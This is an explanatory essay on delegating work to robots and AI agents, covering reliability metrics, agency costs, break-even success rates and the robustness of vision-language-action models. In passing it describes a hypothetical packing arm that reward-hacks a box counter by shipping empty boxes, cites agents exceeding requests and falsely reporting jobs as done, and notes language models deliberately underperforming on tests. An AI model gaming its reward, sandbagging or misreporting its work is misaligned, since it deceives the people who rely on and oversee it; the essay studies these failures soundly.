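# The reliability of delegated robots and the cost of making them safe

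## Delegating a task to a robot: the basic concepts

Delegation means handing a task to an agent that acts without a person approving each step. People have long delegated to employees, contractors and officials, and they now delegate to machines. A robot, in the broad sense, is any machine that acts on a person's behalf, including physical robots that move things and software agents that write code, send messages or place orders.

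Suppose a factory supervisor wants a robot arm to pack metal brackets into boxes, in a set order, for a car assembly line. She switches it on, tells it what goes where and walks away. Something close to this already happens. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new Google DeepMind model for controlling robots in November 2026. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that a humanoid robot running the company's models then worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each into its matching container, with a reported success rate of 96%. Whether that rate is good enough depends on the consequences of the failures.

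*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority to carry out a task, and points out that this includes discretion over how to do it, because nobody spells out every step. Once the supervisor walks off, the arm has to decide which bracket to lift first and how hard to squeeze. Its authority still has limits, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes an agent that chooses badly within its authority from one that acts outside it. An arm that packs brackets so loosely that they scratch has chosen badly, while one that empties the neighbouring station's bins has exceeded its authority, even if it packs the contents neatly.

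The policy, the learned rule by which an agent turns what it perceives into its next action, fills in the missing steps. In the most capable physical robots, the policy is usually a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements. Engineers typically train such networks to imitate human operators across many tasks, such as folding clothes or making coffee (Agia, 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*). The resulting program contains no explicit instruction such as "grip the bracket by its flange", so it is hard to know in advance where the policy will fail and hard to find out afterwards why it did.

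### Four ways for the arm to fail

Capability is what an agent can do at its best or on average. The arm lacks capability if it cannot grip the bracket at all, because its fingers are too wide or because the policy never learned the movement. Capability can be surprisingly uneven, even across similar tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid with many-fingered hands, running an earlier model in the same series, succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in.

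Suppose the arm grips well on Monday but drops half the brackets on Tuesday, when the sun falls on the bins. It has the capability but lacks reliability, which is how consistently and predictably an agent does what it can do, including when conditions vary. Agia judges that today's learned policies fall well short of human reliability and are sensitive to an object's position, the lighting and even the phrasing of the instruction. By contrast, 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that the head of Apptronik, which makes the humanoid in the Mercedes-Benz trial, said performance fell only slightly on the real production line. An average success rate is not enough to judge reliability, because an arm that fails at random once in twenty tries has the same average as an arm that fails all day every twentieth day. The supervisor can plan around the second arm if she knows which day it will fail,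 so researchers measure reliability separately from average success.

A third arm packs every bracket correctly all week but swings into a colleague's hand on Friday. Safety is how rarely an agent causes harm, and how limited the harm is when it does. An agent can have other properties without being safe, and vice versa. An arm that sweeps through the same dangerous arc in every cycle is perfectly predictable but unsafe, while an unplugged arm is perfectly safe but can't do the task.

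In the last failure, engineers have tuned the arm's policy by trial and error, using a counter on the conveyor belt that registers each closed box as the reward signal. An empty box closes faster than a full one, so the policy drifts towards sending empty boxes down the belt. The gripper works, Tuesday's work is like Monday's, and nobody gets hurt. The problem is alignment, the match between what an agent aims at and what the person who delegates wants. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses two terms for the parts of this failure. Reward misspecification is the designers' mistake of giving the system an incomplete objective, and reward hacking is the system's exploitation of the gap.

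The distinctions matter because the repairs differ. A new gripper fixes the first arm, more varied training data may fix the second, and the third needs a guard or a lower speed. None of these repairs would prevent the empty boxes, and a faster gripper would only produce more of them.

These failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. A dropped bracket makes a noise, but a closed empty box looks the same as a full one, and the counter shows record output for the day. Mittal and colleagues found something similar among software agents. They set aside plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, and sorted complaints about agents' conduct, drawn from 163,487 Reddit posts, into 23 kinds, including exceeding the request and falsely reporting a job as done. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures, and the ones users rated most severe were also the ones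 they thought hardest to notice. These are the perceptions of a small group, but they suggest that occasional glances at the output will miss the most serious failures.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists studied this kind of problem long before anyone could delegate a task to a robot. They call the person who delegates the principal and the one who acts the agent. The principal-agent problem is that the agent may not act in the principal's best interests. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides the cost of this problem into three parts.

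If a human packer replaces the arm, the supervisor pays monitoring costs when she walks the floor or installs a camera. Jensen and Meckling also count budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as monitoring. The packer may bear bonding costs, which are what an agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to promise compensation for bad conduct. A deposit against damage is one example. After both have spent as much on these measures as is worthwhile to them, the packer's choices will still differ somewhat from those that would serve the supervisor best, and the money value of that difference is the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss.

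Some residual loss remains even when a principal manages an agent well. Jensen and Meckling hold that it is generally impossible to get ideal decisions from an agent at zero cost, and a sensible principal stops adding supervision once another dollar spent on it prevents less than a dollar of loss.

Much of this applies to the arm. The supervisor can put a scale under the belt to catch empty boxes, and she can cap the arm's speed, which is an operating rule. Any bad packing that remains despite these measures is residual loss. Costs also add up across levels. Jensen and Meckling observe that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, and 凤凰网 describes two levels in the Mercedes-Benz robot, with one model that kept track of the workflow and another that moved the arms and hands.

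Bonding works poorly with robots. A robot arm owns nothing, so it cannot post a deposit, and the threat of dismissal has no effect on it. Its manufacturer can offer a warranty or carry insurance, but the manufacturer has its own interests, so the supervisor then has a second agent to monitor.

The divergence also has a different source when the agent is a robot. Jensen and Meckling's argument starts from two parties who each pursue their own advantage. A packer may slack off to get some rest, but the arm gains nothing from an empty box, and the fault lies in the signal that shaped its policy. Tomašev and colleagues say that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda like a person's, but that a badly chosen objective can produce much the same result. (They add that language models have deliberately underperformed on tests in controlled experiments, so this difference from people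 may not last.) The usual remedies for a reluctant worker, higher pay or a stern talk, therefore have no direct counterpart. A human packer also knows without being told that a box of brackets should contain brackets. Employment contracts are always incomplete, and they work partly because people fill the gaps with common sense.

### Trying to do what is wanted, and doing it

Alignment so far has meant a match of aims. The best-known narrow definition comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he describes an AI as aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).

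The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant has failed, but it is still aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. Better information would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant would also try to judge when to ask, weighing how much the choice matters and how unsure it is against the annoyance of a question.

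The distinction between motive and competence separates two factory robot arms that both ship useless boxes. The first packs steel brackets when the supervisor meant aluminium ones, and the second packs nothing because it is rewarded for each box it closes. If the first arm gets better vision and a better grasp of the order sheet, it packs the right brackets or stops to ask. If the second becomes more capable, it finds quicker ways to close boxes. The strongest reason for keeping motive and competence apart is that ordinary technical progress tends to cure incompetence but can't be presumed to correct a wrong aim.

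The weak point of Christiano's definition is the word "trying". He calls the definition extremely imprecise and concedes that it is unclear how notions like motive apply to a machine. He argues by analogy that we can't assume a system aims at whatever its training rewarded. Evolution shaped humans for reproductive success, yet it would be wrong to describe a person as trying to maximise their number of descendants. It is also not always clear whether a system is mistaken about what someone wants or has a different aim. The box-closing policy, for example, could be described either way. For a robot arm, the only answer may be a prediction of what the policy would do if someone moved the counter.

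The supervisor decides whether to delegate a task based on how often the robot does it correctly, whatever the reason for its failures. An arm that drops every fourth bracket is no use to her, even if it is perfectly aligned.

### When delegation pays

That decision has a simple form. Let p be the success rate, V the value of a success, L the loss from a failure, and c the cost of running the agent and checking its work, which she pays either way. Then

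expected value of delegating = pV − (1 − p)L − c.

Delegation beats leaving the task undone when this is above zero. Multiplying out gives pV − L + pL − c > 0, and collecting the terms in p gives p(V + L) > L + c. The break-even success rate is therefore

p* = (L + c) / (V + L).

Suppose a correctly packed box is worth 10 units to the factory, a badly packed one costs 90 because it stops the assembly line, and running the robot and checking its work costs 1 per box. The break-even success rate is (90 + 1) / (10 + 90), or 91%. Each percentage point of success is worth one unit per box, so an arm that succeeds 96% of the time earns 5 units a box. Humanoid.guide reports a success rate of 89.6% for a two-armed robot on precise insertion tasks under the earlier Gemini Robotics 2, and 78.9% for collecting tools into kits. At the same hypothetical stakes, the factory would lose 1.4 units per task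 at the first rate and 12.1 at the second, so it would do better without the robot in both cases.

The threshold depends mostly on L. If a bad box caused a loss of only 10 units, the arm would break even at 55%. If the loss were 990, the arm would need 99.1%. Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that affect these quantities: its criticality, whether anyone can undo the effects, and how hard it is to verify the result. A mistake in an email does less harm in a draft, which someone can delete, than after the email is sent.

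Checking alone can also cancel the gain from delegating. When c exceeds V, the break-even rate rises above 100%, so no agent is good enough. Mittal and colleagues open with a user in this position, who supervises most of a coding agent's work and finds that this takes several times longer than doing the work alone. The arm's 91% threshold also assumes that the box would otherwise go unpacked. If a human packer would bring in a net 3 units a box, the arm has to beat that, and its threshold rises to 94%.

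The formula's result is only as reliable as the numbers used in it. 宋 notes that the Mercedes-Benz pilot was a proof of concept and that the companies disclosed neither its length nor the number of trials. If the robot had succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 80% to 99%, too wide to show whether it meets a 91% threshold. If it had succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the interval would be roughly 95% to 97%, entirely above the threshold.

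The loss L hides more, because it is an average. Suppose one factory has a hundred failures with a loss of 90 units each, and another has ninety-nine dropped brackets at 1 unit each and one crushed hand at 8,901. The average loss is 90 in both, so the formula treats the factories alike, though few people who worked in them would. If the injured worker bears the loss from the crushed hand, the owner's figure for L may also leave it out.

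Suppose the supervisor installs a light curtain, a sensor that halts the arm whenever someone reaches in. The lost time raises c from 1 to 3, and the average loss from a failure drops from 90 to 40. The break-even rate falls to 86%. An arm that succeeds 90% of the time goes from losing 1 unit a box to earning 2. At 96%, the arm earns 5 units a box with or without the curtain. At 99%, the curtain cuts earnings from 8 units to 6.5. As the arm gets more reliable, the curtain looks more like a pure expense on the owner's books, even though an injury to someone's hand would be just as serious as before.

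This arithmetic raises two questions. Why do agents that can plainly do a task often fall short of the success rate their owners need, or seem to reach it in tests but then fall below it in use? And how much finished work, speed and money do we have to give up to make their failures rarer and less harmful? Language model researchers call this loss the alignment tax, and someone has to be willing to accept it while a rival sells the arm without the curtain.

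## Capability and reliability

A success rate is an average, so very different agents can have the same one. Suppose two robot arms each have ten packing tasks, one for each kind of bracket, and both succeed 80% of the time. The first arm is steady. It always packs eight kinds correctly and always fails on the other two, whose flanges are too thin for its fingers. The second arm is erratic, with an 80% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the kind of bracket.

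In one pass through the ten tasks, the steady arm produces eight good boxes and the erratic arm averages eight. Repeating the test shows the difference between them. If the supervisor gives each arm five tries at every task, the steady arm succeeds at least once on 80% of the tasks, the same eight as before. The erratic arm has a 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, chance of failing all five tries at a task, so it succeeds at least once 99.97% of the time. If she requires success on all five tries, the steady arm still scores 80%, while the erratic arm drops to 0.8⁵, or 33%.

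Researchers write the first measure as pass@k and the second as pass^k, where k is the number of tries. Pass@k is closer to capability, because it shows what an agent can do given enough chances, while pass^k is closer to reliability.

A third measure, outcome consistency, measures whether repeated tries at a task end the same way. If p is the success rate on one task, outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. It equals 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time on every task. The steady arm scores 1 on every task, including the two it never manages, so its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic arm scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, the measure means little without a success rate beside it.

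Which arm is better depends on the job. With the earlier stakes, a good box is worth 10 units, a bad one costs 90, and running the arm and checking its work costs 1. At 80% reliability, either arm loses an average of 11 units a box. The supervisor can make the steady arm profitable by giving the two awkward brackets to a person. The arm then earns 9 units on each of the other eight tasks, or 72 in all. She can't do the same with the erratic arm, because no task is safe to leave with it.

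Now suppose a scale catches every bad box before it leaves the station, and each repacking costs only another unit. The erratic arm needs 1.25 tries per box on average, so it earns 8.75 units on each of the ten tasks, or 87.5 in total. The steady arm gains nothing from trying again and still earns 72. An erratic agent therefore suits work that is easy to check and harmless to retry, such as drafting code that has to pass a set of tests, but it's a poor choice for sending payments.

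Real agents can differ this sharply. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave language models 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked the resulting database records, so a message confirming a refund didn't count unless the refund had been recorded. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs and Kimi-K3, whose parameters anyone can download, in 57.4%. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 20 runs on 46.9% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 on only 17.6%. The spread of their results across tasks implies an outcome consistency of about 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.51 for Kimi-K3.

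An agent can get the same score in two runs while passing different tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026) reports that one agent for operating computer interfaces passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but about 48 tasks had different results between the runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks had at least one success in five runs, but only 12 of those succeeded in all five.

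A single model can also be inconsistent on one kind of task and consistent on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports results for GLM-5.3-Flash, which attempted each task three times. In the "go" category, it succeeded at least once on 54% of the tasks and every time on 31%, so retrying would help. In the "divert" category, it failed all 18 tasks on every attempt, so retrying would waste money.

### Four dimensions of reliability

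Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The supervisor can supply all three for a robot arm that packs brackets, but they are much harder to supply for a software agent that may meet any website or request.

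Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore offer working measurements rather than a single probability. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and found the same four concerns in each field. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is how much of its performance it keeps when conditions change. Predictability is whether people can tell from its stated confidence when it will fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how rarely it breaks rules and how little harm results. They split these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The table groups a few that work alike. In it, c is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

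| Dimension | Metric | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | mean of (2p − 1)² | Do repeated tries end the same way? |
| Consistency | Trajectory (two metrics) | 1 − average difference between the action records of two runs | Does the agent take the same kinds of action, and in the same order? |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean) | Do cost and time stay steady? |
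| Robustness | Faults, environment, wording (three metrics) | accuracy under perturbation ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | What share of its performance does the agent keep? |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate | When the agent is 80% confident, does it succeed 80% of the time? |
| Predictability | Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | Is the agent more confident when it is right? |
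| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − mean of (c − y)² | How good are the confidence figures overall? |
| Safety | Compliance | tasks without a violation ÷ all tasks | How often does the agent keep to the rules? |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity among tasks with a violation | How mild are the violations? |

People easily confuse calibration with discrimination. Suppose the steady arm, which succeeds 80% of the time, reports 80% confidence on every box. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the supervisor choose which boxes to check. Princeton's *Methodology* counts a tie in confidence as half, so the arm's discrimination is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

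Now suppose the robot reports 60% confidence on the eight brackets it can pack and 50% on the two it can't. Its calibration falls to 0.58, but its discrimination is perfect, so the supervisor can send every low-confidence box to a person. If it reported 100% and 0%, it would score 1 on every measure of predictability.

The erratic arm can't do this in advance. Nothing about the bracket determines whether the arm will succeed, so its best honest forecast is 80% every time, which earns a Brier score of 0.84. An inconsistent agent is therefore hard to predict even when it is honest about its limits. The arm may do better after the task, since it can notice that it has dropped a bracket. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents for confidence only after each task, so their predictability scores help more directly with deciding which finished work to check than with deciding which work to delegate.

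### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues average outcome, trajectory and resource consistency into one score, average the three robustness ratios into another, and use the Brier score for predictability. They then average these three scores to get an agent's overall reliability, and report safety separately.

Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as the breach of a hard limit, because the worst violations are rare and an average would hide them. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that behaves well in 99 tasks out of 100 and causes a catastrophe in the other scores 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of overall reliability, the catastrophe would lower the total by only 0.0025, which the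 agent could offset by keeping its costs slightly more consistent.

Separate reporting solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is an average too. An agent with a trivial violation in 4 tasks out of 100 scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which is also 0.99. The average loss L had the same problem, because it combined a crushed hand with dropped brackets in one number. Anyone choosing between these two agents has to look at the individual violations.

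*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rejects a composite score and recommends that testers keep every metric separate and set a minimum for each before the runs begin. This seems the better rule for anyone deciding whether to delegate, because it prevents a strong result on one metric from hiding a dangerous result on another.

### What two years of models show

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

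Each agent attempted every task five times. The team turned off random word sampling where a model allowed it, so that any variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs they changed the data format or made tools fail. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o searched the records for broken rules.

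Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, still covered 15 agents in late November 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tracker does not show whether the same pattern holds for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

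Compliance improved most clearly. Recent models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Calibration also improved from a low base, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. The τ-bench plots show severe overconfidence in every agent, with modest progress only in the newer Claude models.

Agents got little better at telling their successes from their failures. On the dashboard, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has the lowest. Its Brier score (where higher is better) is 0.81, below the 0.84 it would have scored by answering "80%" every time. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated or worsened in some of the newest models. The paper describes a general improvement on τ-bench, but there too most agents' confidence was almost useless for deciding which answers to discard. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7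 gave confidence estimates that were modestly useful for this.

Consistency also changed little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order. The money, time and computation they used also varied, typically by about 20% to 40% of the average. Outcome consistency on the dashboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The four agents with accuracy above 74% have the four highest consistency scores, so capability and consistency are somewhat related. But Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

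Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways. Another possible explanation is that the metric gives high scores to agents that fail consistently. The weakest agent on the dashboard succeeds only 16.7% of the time, but its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of ten stronger agents.

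Small models look much worse when only repeated success counts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five tries at each of 467 tasks that involved sending requests to other software. For the leading models, the share of tasks completed on all five tries was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate, but the gap was 14.6 points for GPT-5 mini and 26.3 for GPT-5.4 mini. The share of tasks completed at least once in five tries differed by only seven points between the best and worst models, while the share completed on all five differed by 44. Small models may well be consistent, but partly because they fail some tasks on every try.

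The Princeton study has several limitations. It used only two benchmarks, which cover a narrow range of work, and a single task on τ-bench accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The team used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and a different one might have changed the ranking. The safety scores depend on an AI judge, which can make mistakes. None of the agents controlled a physical robot, whose performance also varies with light, friction and worn parts.

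The near-perfect scores for coping with faults also came from mild conditions, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a long outage. The team's code selected 20% of tool calls for a fault, but it then retried each of these calls up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so the agent had to deal with a fault itself in only about 2% of calls.

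The team corrected two problems after its preprint. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so the erratic arm would have scored about as badly as a coin toss on most tasks. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, reported a range of 30% to 75% on this metric, which is not comparable with the dashboard's current scores. The new formula gives slightly high scores when there are few runs. With five runs per task, the erratic arm would score 0.49 on average instead of its true 0.36. The second problem was that agents could find some of GAIA's answers in stored files or on other websites. The team blocked access to them before producing the final results.

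### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can identify and guard against, while the other fails on different tasks in every run. Separate measures of reliability might still be unnecessary if agents become reliable once they are capable enough. Rabanser and colleagues address this objection in an appendix and accept it in the extreme case, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. They reply that current agents are far from this limit on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

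Agents with similar average performance can differ in reliability. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average but very different records over 20 tries. Two agents on the Princeton dashboard have accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9%, but their outcome consistency is 0.55 and 0.67. A buyer who saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer one agent over the other in either pair.

The argument from harder benchmarks is weaker. New benchmarks keep researchers' scores from nearing 100%, but a factory's bracket job does not get harder each year. On a fixed job, agents can come to succeed almost every time, and their outcomes must then be consistent. An agent with an average success rate of a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². This floor is 0.36, the erratic arm's score, at a success rate of 80%, but 0.96 at 99%. The small losses among the leading models in APIFlow-Bench,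 whose average success rates were mostly in the high eighties, fit this pattern. The objection is therefore right about consistency on jobs that agents have nearly mastered.

In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unreliability stopped mattering in high-stakes unsupervised work. By the earlier break-even formula, the packing arm would need 99.9% accuracy if each failure cost 8,990 units, and 99.999% if each cost about 900,000. Where the threshold is only 91%, the supervisor may not care much whether the remaining failures are predictable, and she would care even less if she reviewed every box herself. Rabanser and colleagues likewise say that unreliability matters less for coding assistants and other tools whose output a person approves, because that person catches many of the mistakes. In March 2026, Princeton's *Response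 to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* stated that no current agent came close to that 99.9% to 99.999% range.

Agents may still become fully reliable. According to the blog post, a straight line through the early results would reach full reliability in about three years, but progress is unlikely to follow that line because each tenfold cut in failures will probably be about as hard as the one before. This expectation is a judgement, and two years of data on 15 models are not enough to settle it.

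High accuracy wouldn't establish safety or robustness, two of the four dimensions. A success rate doesn't measure safety because a mislabelled box and a crushed hand each count as one failure. It doesn't establish robustness because it describes only the conditions of the test. To show with 95% confidence that an arm fails less than once in a thousand boxes, the supervisor would need about 3,000 test boxes in a row without a failure. If she ran them all on cloudy days, she still wouldn't know how well the arm works when the sun shines on the bins.

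## Changed conditions and incomplete instructions

Agents with the skill for a job can still fail because their surroundings differ from those in training, their instructions leave out something important, or they misunderstand their situation.

### How a policy ties a movement to a camera angle

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web images and text to connect pictures with words. As Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe, engineers then train it on large collections of robot recordings, and finally on a few demonstrations of the particular job. In a demonstration, an expert controls the arm while a computer records the camera images, the arm's position and the movement at each moment. The network receives the same images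 and the instruction, and outputs a movement of its own. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network to shrink the average of

|a − π(images, arm position, instruction)|

where a is the expert's movement and π is the policy.

This formula doesn't refer to brackets or boxes, so any pattern in the recordings that predicts the expert's movement will shrink the gap, even if the pattern holds only in that room. Suppose a camera hangs straight above the table and one pixel in its image covers one millimetre. If the camera never moves during the demonstrations, the policy can learn to move the gripper 100 mm to the right when a bracket appears 100 pixels to its right. If someone then bumps the camera and twists it by 30 degrees, the same bracket appears 87 pixels to the right and 50 pixels up. The arm can still grip as well as before, but it moves 87 mm right and 50 mm forward and closes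 its fingers 52 mm away from the bracket.

Tsagkas and colleagues developed w²VLA, a model that marks the target object's location in each image. Its success rate on simulated tasks fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. They attribute the drop to the model having learned a link between image locations and arm movements that held only for the camera position used in training.

A policy can also tie a movement to the object it was trained on. On a real arm, the same researchers trained three models on pairs of tasks, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back 5 cm, with 16 demonstrations of each task. They then tested swapped combinations, such as rotating the banana. Two existing models, OTTER and π0.5 (from the company Physical Intelligence), mostly went to the right object but repeated the movement they had learned for it. The average score for π0.5 fell from 95.8% to 38.2%.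 Touching the right object earned one of the three available points, so a score near a third can mean that the robot reached the right object but made the wrong movement. w²VLA, which receives the object and the action as separate inputs, still scored 91.7%. This design largely prevented the model from confusing objects with actions, but the model still failed when the camera moved.

### Measuring the damage

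Researchers report the drop in a robot's success rate under changed conditions as either absolute or relative, and the two are easy to confuse. If an arm's success rate falls from 90% to 60%, the absolute drop is 30 percentage points and the relative drop is a third. A fall from 30% to 20% is also a relative drop of a third, but only 10 points. An owner can use the absolute drop to estimate how many more failures to expect, while the relative drop measures how much of its normal performance the policy has lost.

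*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. The models succeeded 91% of the time on average before the researchers changed one kind of condition at a time. The table lists the average absolute drop in success rate across the ten models, followed by the results for π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), which succeeded 94.2% of the time without any changes.

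| What changed | Average drop, ten models (points) | π0's success rate | π0's relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 15.8% | 83% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 6.6% | 93% |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 79.4% | 16% |
| Object layout | 30 | 70.4% | 25% |
| Lighting | 30 | 79.6% | 15% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 61.0% | 35% |
| Background textures | 23 | 78.5% | 17% |

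The changes that Fei and colleagues call modest vary a lot in size. Some tilted the camera by 2 degrees, while others moved it to twice its normal distance. The effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Changed lighting lowered the score of the original OpenVLA, an openly available model, by 72 points, but lowered the score of an improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, by only 11.

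Much of that difference seems to come from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the hand and shows the object up close. When Fei and colleagues removed the wrist view from OpenVLA-OFT and retrained it, its success rate with the main camera moved fell from 59.7% to 16.8%. When they instead blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time.

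Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target object had moved. They seemed to have partly memorised where it would be.

Newer models do better. Tsagkas and colleagues quote results from another research group in which π0.5 succeeded on 84.6% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, compared with 53.6% for π0 in Fei and colleagues' tests. π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time under normal conditions, so the changes lowered its success rate by about 12 points. In the hypothetical factory, where the break-even rate is 91%, that drop would still turn a gain of 5.9 units a box into a loss of 6.4.

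### Why ignoring the instruction looks like robustness

Rewording the instruction reduced performance less than most other changes did, but rewording would also have no effect on a policy that ignores instructions and moves only according to what its cameras show. Robustness scores often divide performance under a change by normal performance, as Rabanser and colleagues do for the wording of software agents' tasks, and this policy would score a perfect 1 on such a measure. For example, an arm that always packs steel brackets will succeed on every rewording of "pack the steel brackets", but it will also pack steel when the supervisor asks for aluminium.

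Fei and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA-OFT relies on its instructions by giving it none. Its performance hardly changed on one group of tasks and dropped significantly only on the longest tasks. They then changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero because the models tended to carry on with the original task.

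Fei and colleagues conclude that models tend to ignore language completely. The evidence is strong for OpenVLA-OFT but weaker for the models as a group. The original OpenVLA's score fell 50 points when the wording changed, so the words must have affected its movements, even if it interpreted them poorly.

Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, found the same contrast between two other models, π0.5 and ACT. ACT is a much smaller network with no earlier training on web data, and they added an input to it for the instruction. Both models learned from 100 demonstrations per task. The tests covered 28 simulated one-arm and two-arm tasks and 19 kinds of change, with 200 attempts for each combination of task and change.

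Rewording the instruction lowered ACT's success rate by less than one point, but lowered π0.5's by 19 points on one-arm tasks and 24 on two-arm tasks. The 24-point drop is larger than π0.5's original two-arm success rate of 12.6% because Morgan and colleagues left out of the average drop any task that a model could do less than 10% of the time. In relative terms, rewording reduced π0.5's two-arm success by 63.6%, almost as much as deleting the instruction did (72.2%).

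ACT hardly changed its behavior even when given instructions for a different task, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores them. It also succeeded more often than π0.5 under normal conditions. A buyer who compared only success rates and resistance to rewording would therefore choose the model that probably can't follow instructions. Besides testing resistance to rewording, a fair test has to check that the robot does something different when the meaning changes.

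### From simulation to real robots

Almost all of these numbers come from simulations. Morgan and colleagues checked theirs by repeating five of the one-arm tasks on a real robot, with 20 attempts under each of seven conditions. The simulated success rates explained only about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). The simulations predicted relative drops better. The share of normal performance that the policy kept differed between simulation and the real robot by 12.3 percentage points on average. Simulations may therefore be a reasonable guide to which changes will hurt performance most, but they poorly predict how often a real robot will succeed.

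This check used only ACT. It included deleted instructions but no reworded ones, and instructions seem to have no effect on ACT anyway. No one has tested whether π0.5 would lose as much performance from rewording on a real robot.

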